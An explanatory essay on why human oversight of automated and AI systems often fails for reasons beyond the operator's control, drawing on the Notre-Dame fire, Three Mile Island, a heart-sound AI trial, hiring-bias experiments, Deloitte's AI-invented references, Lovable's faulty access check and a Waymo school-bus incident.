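# Why human-in-the-loop oversight fails for reasons outside the operator's control

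## What a human in the loop is for, and how oversight fails

A human in the loop, or operator, is a person whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. Examples include the safety driver in a self-driving test car, the bank clerk who signs off a loan that a scoring program recommends, the doctor who confirms what image software has found on a scan, and the programmer who has to press "approve" before an AI agent deletes a folder. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on files, accounts or other software.

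Organisations put a human in the loop mainly as a safeguard. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main objective. They also list the hopes that people may weigh ethical considerations and social norms better than a machine does, and may cope better with unusual cases. Legislators share these hopes, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence that people can do this as mixed, since operators have caught machine errors in some settings and in others have followed wrong outputs or overruled right ones. A further difficulty is that the buyer often wants the system because it is supposed to decide better than the experts who then have to check it.

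Other people decide much of what the operator will see, how long the operator has to react and which buttons work. Even so, "human error" is the easiest explanation when the safeguard fails.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use "in the loop" for people who take an active part while the system runs, which excludes those who helped train it. A human *on* the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. When the human is *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene while the machine runs. Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how much the person can change, which these labels barely indicate. In trivial monitoring, the operator can only let the machine proceed or halt it. In an endpoint action, the operator makes one real decision after the machine finishes its work, such as choosing among the routes that a navigation program offers. In an involved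 interaction, the machine prompts the operator for several answers as it works, and those answers change the result.

### The chain of oversight

For an operator to prevent a harm, six things have to happen in order. The machine produces an output, and a screen, sound or message conveys some of it to the operator. The operator notices it, judges whether anything is wrong, and acts. The action then has to take effect before the harm occurs. If any step fails, the operator can't prevent the harm. For example, even an attentive expert can't stop a machine in time if the stop button doesn't work.

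Even a flawless operator cannot make oversight more reliable than the other links in the chain allow. Suppose that each of the six links holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). If the operator never failed to notice, judge or act correctly, the chain would still hold only about 86% of the time, because the other three links could still fail. These numbers are invented, and real links do not fail independently, but the same limit applies in practice.

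### Four conditions, and who supplies them

Sterz and colleagues define oversight as effective if and only if the operator meets four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the operator can make a difference to the system or its effects. An operator lacks it if the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call such options "pseudo-options". *Epistemic access* means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would cause. *Self-control* means that the operator can choose any available action and carry it out, which rules out someone who is badly short of sleep. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

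The list omits competence because it affects oversight through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to know enough and to use the available powers well. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the job.

Operators control only some of what effective oversight requires. Sterz and colleagues name sixteen factors that help or hinder it. Five belong to the technical design, five to the working environment and six to the individual. But the individual factors include training, which the employer decides whether to provide, and exhaustion, which depends a good deal on the rota. All five design factors affect the operator's power or knowledge. The list doesn't weight the factors, and it is based on reasoning about how they usually work rather than on measurement. Still, it suggests that a conscientious operator probably couldn't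 make up for poor design and working conditions.

Self-control and intentions, the two conditions that sound most personal, also depend on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders. The person loses self-control because of how the job was designed. A job can also distort intentions, as when a hiring manager has to both guard against unfair rankings and deliver the best-looking candidates. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) ties the four conditions to stimulating tasks, autonomy and a role that people can identify with, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop somebody with bad intentions. Some experimental evidence also supports the link between power and knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt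 less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had a choice.

The four conditions map roughly onto the chain. The provider is the company that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it and sets the working conditions.

| Link in the chain | What has to hold | Condition | Who mostly supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
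| The machine produces an output | It is right, or wrong in a way a person can detect | Epistemic access | Provider |
| The operator is shown something | The display includes the fact that matters | Epistemic access | Provider |
| The operator notices | Attention is free and awake | Self-control | Deployer and operator |
| The operator judges | Training and time suffice | Epistemic access | Deployer and operator |
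| The operator acts | The person is willing and has the authority | Fitting intentions, self-control, causal power | Operator and deployer |
| The act takes effect | The control works and there is time left | Causal power | Provider and deployer |

### When a failure is beyond the operator's control

Aviation had to separate errors caused by the person from errors caused by the situation well before today's AI systems existed. It uses the substitution test, which *Consequences 7*, part of a guide to the fair handling of mistakes at work, credits to Johnston (1995), a human factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus. In Vietnam Airlines' published version, peers imagine someone else in the same situation and judge whether a person who was equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error. If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the next step is to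 check whether poor training or a bad posting explains the error, before considering negligence. A flow chart by the aviation safety consultancy Baines Simmons (2005), based on the work of the psychologist James Reason, follows the same order. Reason also put a foresight test before the substitution test, to check whether the person had knowingly done something that any competent colleague would have seen as raising the odds of an error.

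Under this test, an oversight failure is beyond the operator's control if a competent, willing person in the same position, with the same information, time and powers, would probably not have prevented it. "Would probably not" is deliberately stricter than the airline's "could have", which excuses nearly everything because almost anyone could make almost any slip.

The test is limited because it relies on the judgement of peers, who usually know the outcome. The result also depends on what the substitute has in common with the operator. If the operator was untrained, an equally untrained substitute will fail too, but an experienced one may not, even though the original operator did nothing to deserve blame. The test also clears people for weaknesses that nearly everybody has. If most people stop checking a machine that has been right a thousand times, an operator who stopped checking passes,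 even though that lapse contributed to the harm. Passing is fair to the operator, but it doesn't show the designer what to fix, because the test can clear someone without identifying what else went wrong.

### Five places to look

Chiodo and colleagues offer a list for that purpose, running from the least human kind of failure to the most.

1. The machine fails: it meets inputs nobody planned for, or produces biased or wrong outputs.
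2. The process and workflow fail: the operator has too little power or too little time, or the warning comes late.
3. The interface between human and machine fails: the output is incomplete or incomprehensible, the layout is poor, or (they put it here) the operator lacks training.
4. The human fails, through bias, fatigue, overload or a lack of courage.
5. Outside circumstances get in the way, among them unreasonable laws, political pressure and a poor safety culture.

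The list grew out of conversations one of the researchers had between 2020 and 2022 while serving on the ethics advisory board of an accelerator programme for AI startups, advising more than 25 of them, and running in-depth workshops with three other companies. The technical founders understood machine failures well but tended to blame the user for much of the rest. Several times, the researcher was told that a problem would be human error and therefore not the company's responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues divided these other failures into four categories, then compared the result with the research literature, including older work on industrial automation.

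The five categories are a checklist with sensible origins, but they are not based on a count of incidents and cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs. Chiodo and colleagues base their claim that failures are "usually due to poor integration" of human and machine on a handful of case studies. The categories also overlap. Fatigue is listed under the human and lack of rest under the workflow, so an operator who falls asleep on a second shift belongs in both.

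### The Notre-Dame fire

On 15 April 2019, fire destroyed the spire and most of the roof of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. Smoke detectors raised an alarm, and people had to confirm it before anybody called the fire brigade. Although no AI was involved, Chiodo and colleagues use the case to illustrate a failed endpoint action, and enough original reporting exists to check their account.

*Notre-Dame came far closer to collapsing than people knew* (Peltier, Glanz and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account, based on scores of interviews and hundreds of documents. At 6:18 in the evening, a red light and the word "Feu" (fire) appeared on the alarm panel. The employee watching the panel was on his third day in the job. He had started at seven in the morning, his replacement had not come, and he was working a double shift. He radioed a church guard, who checked the attic of the sacristy, a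 small building next to the cathedral, and found nothing. The employee phoned his manager, who didn't pick up but later called back and worked out the mistake. The guard then climbed 300 steps to the right attic, where the fire was already out of control. At 6:48 he radioed the employee to call the fire brigade. An earlier New York Times article, *Notre-Dame's Safety Planners Underestimated the Risk, With Devastating Results* (2019), puts the first alarm at 6:20 and the call at 6:51. Either way, the delay was about half an hour.

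The detectors picked up the smoke while there was still time to send somebody, and the trouble began with the message on the alarm panel. According to Peltier and colleagues, the message followed "fire" with a zone, "Attic Nave Sacristy", and the code ZDA-110-3-15-1 for one of more than 160 detectors and manual alarms. It ended with the words "aspirating framework", which meant a detector in the cathedral's attic. Chiodo and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the panel showed only a short message, "fire", with no location. The error matters because the message did give the location, but only to a reader who knew that "framework" was another name for that attic. For anyone else, the only familiar place names were in the zone label, and one of them was the sacristy.

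Elytis, the security company that employed the man at the panel, and the cathedral dispute how much of this reached the guard. Elytis insisted that its employee passed the location on correctly. Its chief executive argued that the cathedral has only one wooden framework, and that a guard who had gone straight there would have seen smoke. A spokesman for the cathedral said that several people with radios heard only "Attic Nave Sacristy". Both had an interest in their version, and the rector declined to make the church's employees available for interviews. Siemens, which had supplied the detectors, told the New York Times that it had no service contract and could not comment on how people had operated the system.

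The procedure was slow even as designed. Benjamin Mouton, the architect who oversaw the fire protection, estimated that a fit guard would need six minutes to reach the attic. The brigade's journey and climb would have brought even a flawless response to about 20 minutes. Mouton had assumed that old oak burns slowly. The alarm post was also thinly staffed. Brigitte Kuster, a member of parliament, wrote in 2021 that two full-time agents had been recommended for the post, and cited a television investigation's claim that the regional culture office had cut the number to one in 2015. The ministry's answer, in the Assemblée nationale's *Sécurité incendie à Notre-Dame de Paris*, confirms that the state paid for one trained agent there each day. The ministry added that the church and the national monuments centre each provided someone with fire-safety training during opening hours, but did not say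 whether the post had once had two agents.

Nothing in the reporting supports Chiodo and colleagues' claim that the employee called his manager because he was "lacking courage". The plan was to call the fire brigade only after somebody had found a fire, and the guard had just found none. When a new employee has an alarm on the panel and an all-clear over the radio, asking his manager what to do next is much what most employers would want.

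The plan required a check partly because the fire brigade wanted one. A spokesman for the Paris brigade confirmed that fire alarms in France never alert it automatically, because so many are false, and that firefighters ask for somebody to go and look first. This requirement may not be a law, although Chiodo and colleagues list it under unreasonable laws. A deputy complained in another question to the Assemblée nationale that no comparable legal provision governs such checks for fire alarms. The requirement was not obviously unreasonable either, since a security guard quoted in ESSEC Business School's *The fire at Notre Dame could have been avoided* recalled more than ten false alarms a day at one time. Machines that act without a check can also do damage. The planners had rejected sprinklers for fear of flooding the structure, and in November 2026, according to Cedar News' *Paris* (2026),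 the cathedral's fire-suppression system went off by accident and caused a flood.

Another newcomer at the panel, eleven hours into a double shift, would probably have done no better. An experienced agent who could read the message might have sent the guard to the right attic by about 6:24, saving some 24 minutes. So the mistake was avoidable, though probably not by the man on duty. Avoiding it might not have saved the roof. Jonathan Barnett, a fire safety expert whom the New York Times consulted, said that nobody can put out heavy timber once it starts to burn, and even in the planners' best case, water would not have reached the attic before 6:38.

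## Machine errors the reviewer has no means of detecting

Operators are often there in case the machine is wrong. A reviewer, meaning an operator who checks a machine's outputs, can normally catch an error only if it leaves a sign, which is some difference between the wrong output and a right one that the reviewer can see and knows how to read. If a loan program gives an applicant's age as 212, any clerk will notice the mistake. If it gives a score of 640 to somebody who should have had 710, the clerk sees only an ordinary number. A poor display can hide a sign that exists elsewhere in the system, but even a perfect display won't help if the error left no sign.

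Many wrong outputs look exactly like right ones. An AI that labels heart sounds displays the same word, "normal", for a diseased heart it has missed as for a healthy one. A reference invented by a language model has an author, a title and a year, just as a real one does. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents with AI agents, a term it uses broadly enough to include chatbots. In 152 of them (22%), nobody noticed an error until it had affected people or later actions. In 114 of those 152, the system had little autonomy and a person took part at every step, so human involvement did not ensure that errors were caught in time. Because the incidents come from public databases, the counts can't show how common such errors are, and they probably leave out the worst cases, which nobody ever finds.

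Other errors show up only across many cases. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, a review of earlier research, describes diagnostic systems that miss disease more often in dark-skinned patients because of skewed training data. A doctor sees one patient at a time, and each missed diagnosis looks like the kind of miss that any system sometimes makes. Suppose that a system misses 5% of the sick patients in one group and 15% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, somebody needs about 140 confirmed cases from each group:

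(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 137

If 2% of patients have the disease, comparing the groups requires following about 7,000 people in each and finding out later who was ill. A hospital or a software company can do this, but even a careful doctor probably can't do it alone.

A reviewer may also rely on the same bad data as the machine. Suppose that a laboratory swaps the labels on two blood samples. The software reads the result as normal, and the doctor opens the patient's record, sees the same result and agrees. Both reasoned correctly from the data they had, and only a fresh sample would reveal the mistake. A similar problem arises in hiring. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) point out in *Michael is better than Mehmet* that companies often train hiring algorithms on earlier hiring decisions, including prejudiced ones. A manager who compares the algorithm's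 favourites with the firm's past hires will find them similar and be reassured. Confirming that the algorithm never saw anyone's sex or ethnicity doesn't rule out bias either, because seemingly neutral details can correlate with both and stand in for them.

### How much a good reviewer can catch

In a hypothetical example, a machine handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Of those errors, 150 leave a sign the reviewer can see and 350 don't. A good reviewer catches 80% of the errors that leave a sign, or 120. The reviewer also catches 10% of the others, or 35, perhaps by reworking one case in ten from scratch with information from outside the system. In total, the reviewer catches 155 of the 500 errors, or 31%.

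These numbers are invented, but they help show where an improvement would have to come from. A reviewer who never missed a visible error would find 185 errors, or 37%. If the reviewer's skill instead stayed the same and the provider gave half of the hidden errors a visible sign, for instance by showing how uncertain each answer is, the reviewer would find about 278, or just over 55%.

A manager who judged the machine by the errors the reviewer had caught would wrongly conclude that most of its mistakes are ones people can spot. Of the 155 errors in the reviewer's records, 120 (77%) left a sign, but only 30% of all the machine's errors did.

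The 31% also leaves out any errors the reviewer introduces. If the reviewer wrongly overrules 2% of the 9,500 cases the machine got right, that adds 190 errors, more than the 155 that the review removed.

### The heart-sound trial

Something similar happened in the first part of a trial that *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI going wrong. They recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, watched a visual display of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendation.

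The researchers edited the recommendations by hand to control the errors, but told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then ran four blocks of ten recordings, always in the same order, with the AI getting worse from block to block. In the last block they also took the sound and the picture from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half first had to give their own answer, which they could revise after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and the hope is that people who have already thought about a case will be harder to mislead.

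| Block | AI correct | AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants correct, with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58%, worse than unaided |

"Unaided" refers to the first answers of the group that judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answers. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the recordings weren't getting harder. From the second block on, the AI's advice made people less accurate than they would have been alone.

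Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

For a single recording, participants acted quite reasonably in deferring to the AI, given the false 96% accuracy figure that the researchers had supplied. If a participant who believes that figure is right 80% of the time alone (an assumed rate) and makes mistakes independently of the AI, the probability that the AI is right and the participant wrong is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192. The probability of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. The participant should therefore expect the AI to be right in about 86% of their disagreements.

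The *number* of disagreements, however, could reveal the malfunction. On the same assumptions, this participant should disagree with a working AI about twice in ten recordings. In the second block that would rise to four or five, which the participant could easily attribute to a difficult batch. In the last block it would be eight. A working AI would produce that many or more only about once in 5,500 blocks. But participants would have had to keep count to notice this, and nobody had asked them to. The procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe also includes no point at which participants learned the right answer. A computer could easily have kept the count. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor under time pressure.

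That doesn't excuse every mistake in the last block, where the sound and the picture didn't match and the AI contradicted what most participants could hear for themselves. Some participants may well have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it.

In the last block, people who judged first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it suggests that the technique isn't a reliable fix. Those who judged first also became less confident in their initial answers over the trial, even though their accuracy didn't fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they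 doubted the AI.

The trial was small and artificial. Real systems seldom fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and doctors in practice can examine the patient. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, though neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the findings. The last block combined a useless AI with mismatched sound and picture, so its result can't be attributed to either one alone. The middle blocks are closer to conditions a hospital might face, and participants caught some of the errors in them.

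### Biased advice on hiring and lending

Unlike a heart recording, a single hiring decision may contain nothing that would reveal the machine's error. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) describes an experiment in résumé screening. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, each participant chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, the first without advice and the others with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. Four of the five had equal credentials.

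With four equally good candidates and three places, any three make a defensible shortlist, so a participant who accepts a biased recommendation hasn't made an identifiable mistake. The discrimination appears only when somebody adds up the choices. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, interprets research on this subject as suggesting that the loop itself needs a redesign. If the candidates behind the 90% figure were as evenly matched as these, it reflects less badly on the people involved than it seems to. Still, participants could read the candidates' names, and one who saw severely biased advice might have noticed which group it favored.

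The reviewers in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's study had more information. In the online experiment, 260 people looked for the best candidates for two jobs, using scores that appeared to come from an algorithm. Some saw biased scores and others saw unbiased ones. Everyone could edit the scores, so a participant who saw different scores for two similar applicants could correct them.

About 60% of the people who saw biased scores said they had noticed no bias, even when the researchers asked them outright. Yet as a group they changed more scores than the people who saw unbiased ones. The minority who noticed the bias may have made most of these changes, since people who relied less on the algorithm were also more likely to notice it. The result therefore doesn't show that people can correct a bias without recognising it. If someone does correct a score without seeing the pattern, the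 applicant benefits, but the provider doesn't learn about the bias. People with a more negative attitude towards the applicants concerned were more likely to miss the bias, which does count against the operators themselves.

The largest experiment of this kind comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is described in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). According to the European Commission, it involved 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. Their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory AI from discriminating.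 The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not nationality bias.

These professionals rejected 45% of the advice, but they didn't reject it more often when the AI discriminated. One explanation is that a recommendation to turn down one applicant rarely looks discriminatory on its own. Another is that some participants didn't mind the discrimination, since Gaudeul and colleagues also found that people tended to endorse suggestions that agreed with their own leanings. Both are probably true to some extent. Only the first is beyond the operator's control, and the equal acceptance rates don't show how much each contributed.

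### What the more successful reviewers had

Reviewers sometimes improve results. In the second and third blocks of the heart-sound trial, participants were more accurate than the AI, which was right only 60% and 50% of the time. They could do this because the recording gave them evidence about the patient that didn't depend on the AI's answer, whereas an overseer who sees only a score has no such evidence. Participants in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's study could also compare applicants with one another and change each score.

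Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: either the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In the middle blocks, participants met the first standard but failed the second. A hospital in that position would catch some of the AI's errors but would get better diagnoses by switching the AI off. In the first block, participants failed the first standard because they overruled a good AI too often.

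Kaya and Bogers (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of gender bias when people and algorithms recruit together. They stress the importance of human oversight for reducing that bias. This needn't contradict the Joint Research Centre's result, where the fair AI reduced gender bias and the human check on the discriminatory one achieved little. The form of the task may matter a great deal. A recruiter who works with a whole list of candidates can see that it contains nine men and one woman, while an overseer who receives one application at a time can't. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving two groups the same recommendations, one group as a list and the other one at a time.

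### Deloitte's references and Lovable's access check

Some errors leave no sign in the output but are easy to find by checking other sources. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte had to account for errors in an A$440,000 report it had written for an Australian government department. Wang and colleagues recount that the report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, which Deloitte had produced with tools built on the language model GPT-4o. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

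A reasonable check would have caught these errors. Nobody can tell from the page alone that a reference is false, but looking it up takes a few minutes, and a reviewer can check a quotation against the judgment it comes from. At three minutes each, 100 references would take five hours, which is not much for a contract of this size. The check also requires no expertise in the subject, so a competent reviewer with a free afternoon would probably have prevented the errors. Whether a person or the firm is to blame depends on whether Deloitte allowed time for the check and whether the reviewers knew that a language model had supplied the references. If they didn't know, they might reasonably have assumed that whoever cited a source had at least seen it.

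The other case involves Lovable, a Swedish startup whose AI builds websites and apps from plain-language descriptions. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an educational app that Lovable was featuring on its site and found 16 security flaws, six of them critical. The worst was in the code that controls access to data. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that this code gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked logged-in users. It exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Khan reported the flaws through Lovable's support channel, but the company closed his ticket without replying.

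The inverted check turned up in one app, in 2026. Wang and colleagues write that it shipped in more than 170 applications, but they have merged it with a separate case from 2025. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that two employees of Replit, a Lovable competitor, scanned 1,645 apps built with Lovable and found that 170 let anyone read information about their users. The cause was faulty access settings in the database behind those apps.

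An experienced developer making a reasonable check would almost certainly have found the error. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, Khan summarised the logic as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access", which a programmer reading that line would hardly miss. Even without reading the code, a tester could have logged out, requested the list of users and received it. Ordinary use was less likely to reveal the problem. The app had thousands of accounts and appeared to work, so the faulty logic presumably didn't block what most users did every day.

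But Lovable sells its product to people who can't read code and may never have heard of such a test. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that nobody can expect novice developers to audit low-level security settings. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is surely right. The substitution test gives the same result with another novice in the same position.

*CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry for the 2025 flaw in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, notes that Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. In the same spring, Albergotti reports, Lovable was telling customers that it would help to keep their apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security". It had also introduced an automatic scan before publication. According to the Replit employees' report, the scan then tested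 only whether the database's access controls were switched on, not whether they were set correctly. A novice who ran it and saw no warning therefore had good reason to stop looking for flaws, even if the controls were set incorrectly.

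## What the operator is shown

Even when an error leaves a sign, the operator may not see it, because operators seldom see the whole machine or the whole case. They see the lights, pictures, scores and messages that somebody chose to display, and have to infer the rest.

If a safe state and a dangerous one produce exactly the same display, any rule based on the display, such as stopping the machine when a light is red, leads to the same action in both. Attention and training help operators apply a rule reliably, but the operators still can't use the display to tell the two states apart.

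In a hypothetical example, a display appears 20,000 times a year, and the state behind it is dangerous in one of every 200 appearances, or 100 times a year. An operator who always lets the machine proceed misses all 100 dangerous cases, while one who always stops it catches all 100 but also makes 19,900 needless stops. An operator who stops it at random one time in ten catches about 10 dangerous cases and makes about 1,990 needless stops. Any rule for stopping the machine based on this display alone results in an average of 199 needless stops for each dangerous case caught.

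Always stopping the machine is the best rule only if the harm is more than 199 times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop costs €50, the harm has to exceed €9,950. Below that figure, a careful operator should let the machine proceed every time. That operator will be right in 99.5% of cases but will let through a dangerous one about twice a week.

The argument applies only to decisions people make from the display alone. An operator who can read a second gauge, phone somebody or walk over to the machine may get information that differs between the two states. If such a check always gives the right answer and costs €5, making it every time is worthwhile once each harm costs a little over €1,000. Deciding whether a failure was beyond an operator's control therefore requires knowing what else the operator could have looked at. At Notre-Dame, for instance, the alarm panel showed the location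 of the fire, but only someone who knew the vocabulary could understand it.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, stopped working. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as designed. Seconds later, the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close, and the control system cut the electric power holding it open. But the valve stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while cooling water escaped through it, and the reactor core suffered severe damage.

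*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, describes a control panel light that depended on the power supply to a valve. When the power went off, the light went out, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. But the light would have gone out whether the valve closed or stuck open. Its going out showed only that the valve had received the command to close, and nothing in the control room directly showed the valve's position.

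A second instrument misled the crew. They had no gauge for the amount of water in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates the pressure. A high level there normally means the system is full. With the relief valve open, the level rose while the reactor was losing water. Within about five minutes the operators sharply cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were supplying the water the reactor needed.

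However, the crew had some evidence that the valve was open. A thermometer on the pipe behind it read as high as 285°F, and the plant's emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the Kemeny Commission that a leak had kept the pipe at about that temperature before the accident. He also expected it to stay hot for a while, since the valve had just opened. That explanation was reasonable after five minutes but much less convincing after an hour, because a pipe with nothing flowing through it should have cooled.

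The Kemeny Commission concluded that the operators' actions were the main factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It attributed those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. One of those incidents, at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, comes close to a real substitution test. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open there, and the operators also responded to a high pressurizer level by cutting back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, it was not damaged.

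A different crew made the same first mistake but corrected it much sooner. The operators at Three Mile Island did not close a backup valve until 6:22. One testified both that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to try. The misleading light probably excuses the first few minutes completely, but not all of the two hours that followed.

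### The school bus in Austin

Investigators established exactly what the light at Three Mile Island showed, but the public doesn't know what the operator saw in a recent case involving Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. When a scene is ambiguous, Waymo's software can send a question to a remote worker, who may be in another state or country.

The main public account is a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car was driving along East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus on the other side of the road was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three others then drove past it.

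A Waymo's software sent a worker in Novi, Michigan, the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by a passenger car. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

Two days after the NTSB published its preliminary report, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet covered it under a headline that blamed the worker, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had not determined that. Its report doesn't contain the phrase "human error", and the magazine's own article says the agency has yet to establish the probable cause.

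The worker's answer was wrong, but the NTSB hasn't published what the worker saw, how long they looked at it, or how many other requests were waiting (a power cut in San Francisco had caused a backlog at Waymo the month before). Nobody can apply the substitution test without those facts.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the equipment in general terms. Remote workers can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and see a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected around it. If the worker in Novi had a clear live picture of the bus and time to look at it, the display was enough to tell a safe situation from a dangerous one, and a competent colleague would very probably have answered yes. The drawing alone would have been much less useful, because it comes from the same software that was unsure about the signals. The traffic may also have misled the worker,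 because a bus that several drivers are passing looks as if it isn't loading. The NTSB has not published what was on the screen, so this account of what the worker saw is speculation.

It seems unlikely that a slow connection gave the worker outdated information, a possibility raised in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies' use of remote workers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay from its American centres at 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were still out when the car drove on, so the worker's picture would have shown them unless the connection was far slower than usual.

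The working conditions could matter more. Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that workers normally answer requests within seconds, and that the company judges them on correctness and handling time. If workers make a mistake, they immediately lose their certification to answer live requests and have to retrain. These rules give workers reasons to be both careful and quick. Waymo doesn't explain in the letter how it weighs correctness against speed, or whether a worker who is unsure may answer "unclear".

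Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The ratio is a poor measure of workload because the workers don't watch the cars continuously. They take questions from a shared pool, so their workload depends on how many questions come in. Waymo declined to give a senator that number, calling it confidential.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. It asked about the bus, but the answer in effect allowed the car to go. A worker who knew that "No" would send the car past a bus full of children might have checked again. The NTSB hasn't reported whether this worker knew that.

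Waymo's software also had a history of this behaviour. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo acknowledged in December 2025 that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. According to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, about two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. Waymo maintains that its cars can reject a remote worker's advice, and Senator Markey's office asks why the car in this incident didn't.

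Later findings make it less likely that the single wrong answer is the whole explanation. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. The number that involved a remote worker is not public. If it is small, the main fault probably lies in the software, but if many did and different workers gave the same wrong answer, the screen or the question is a more likely cause than any one person's carelessness.

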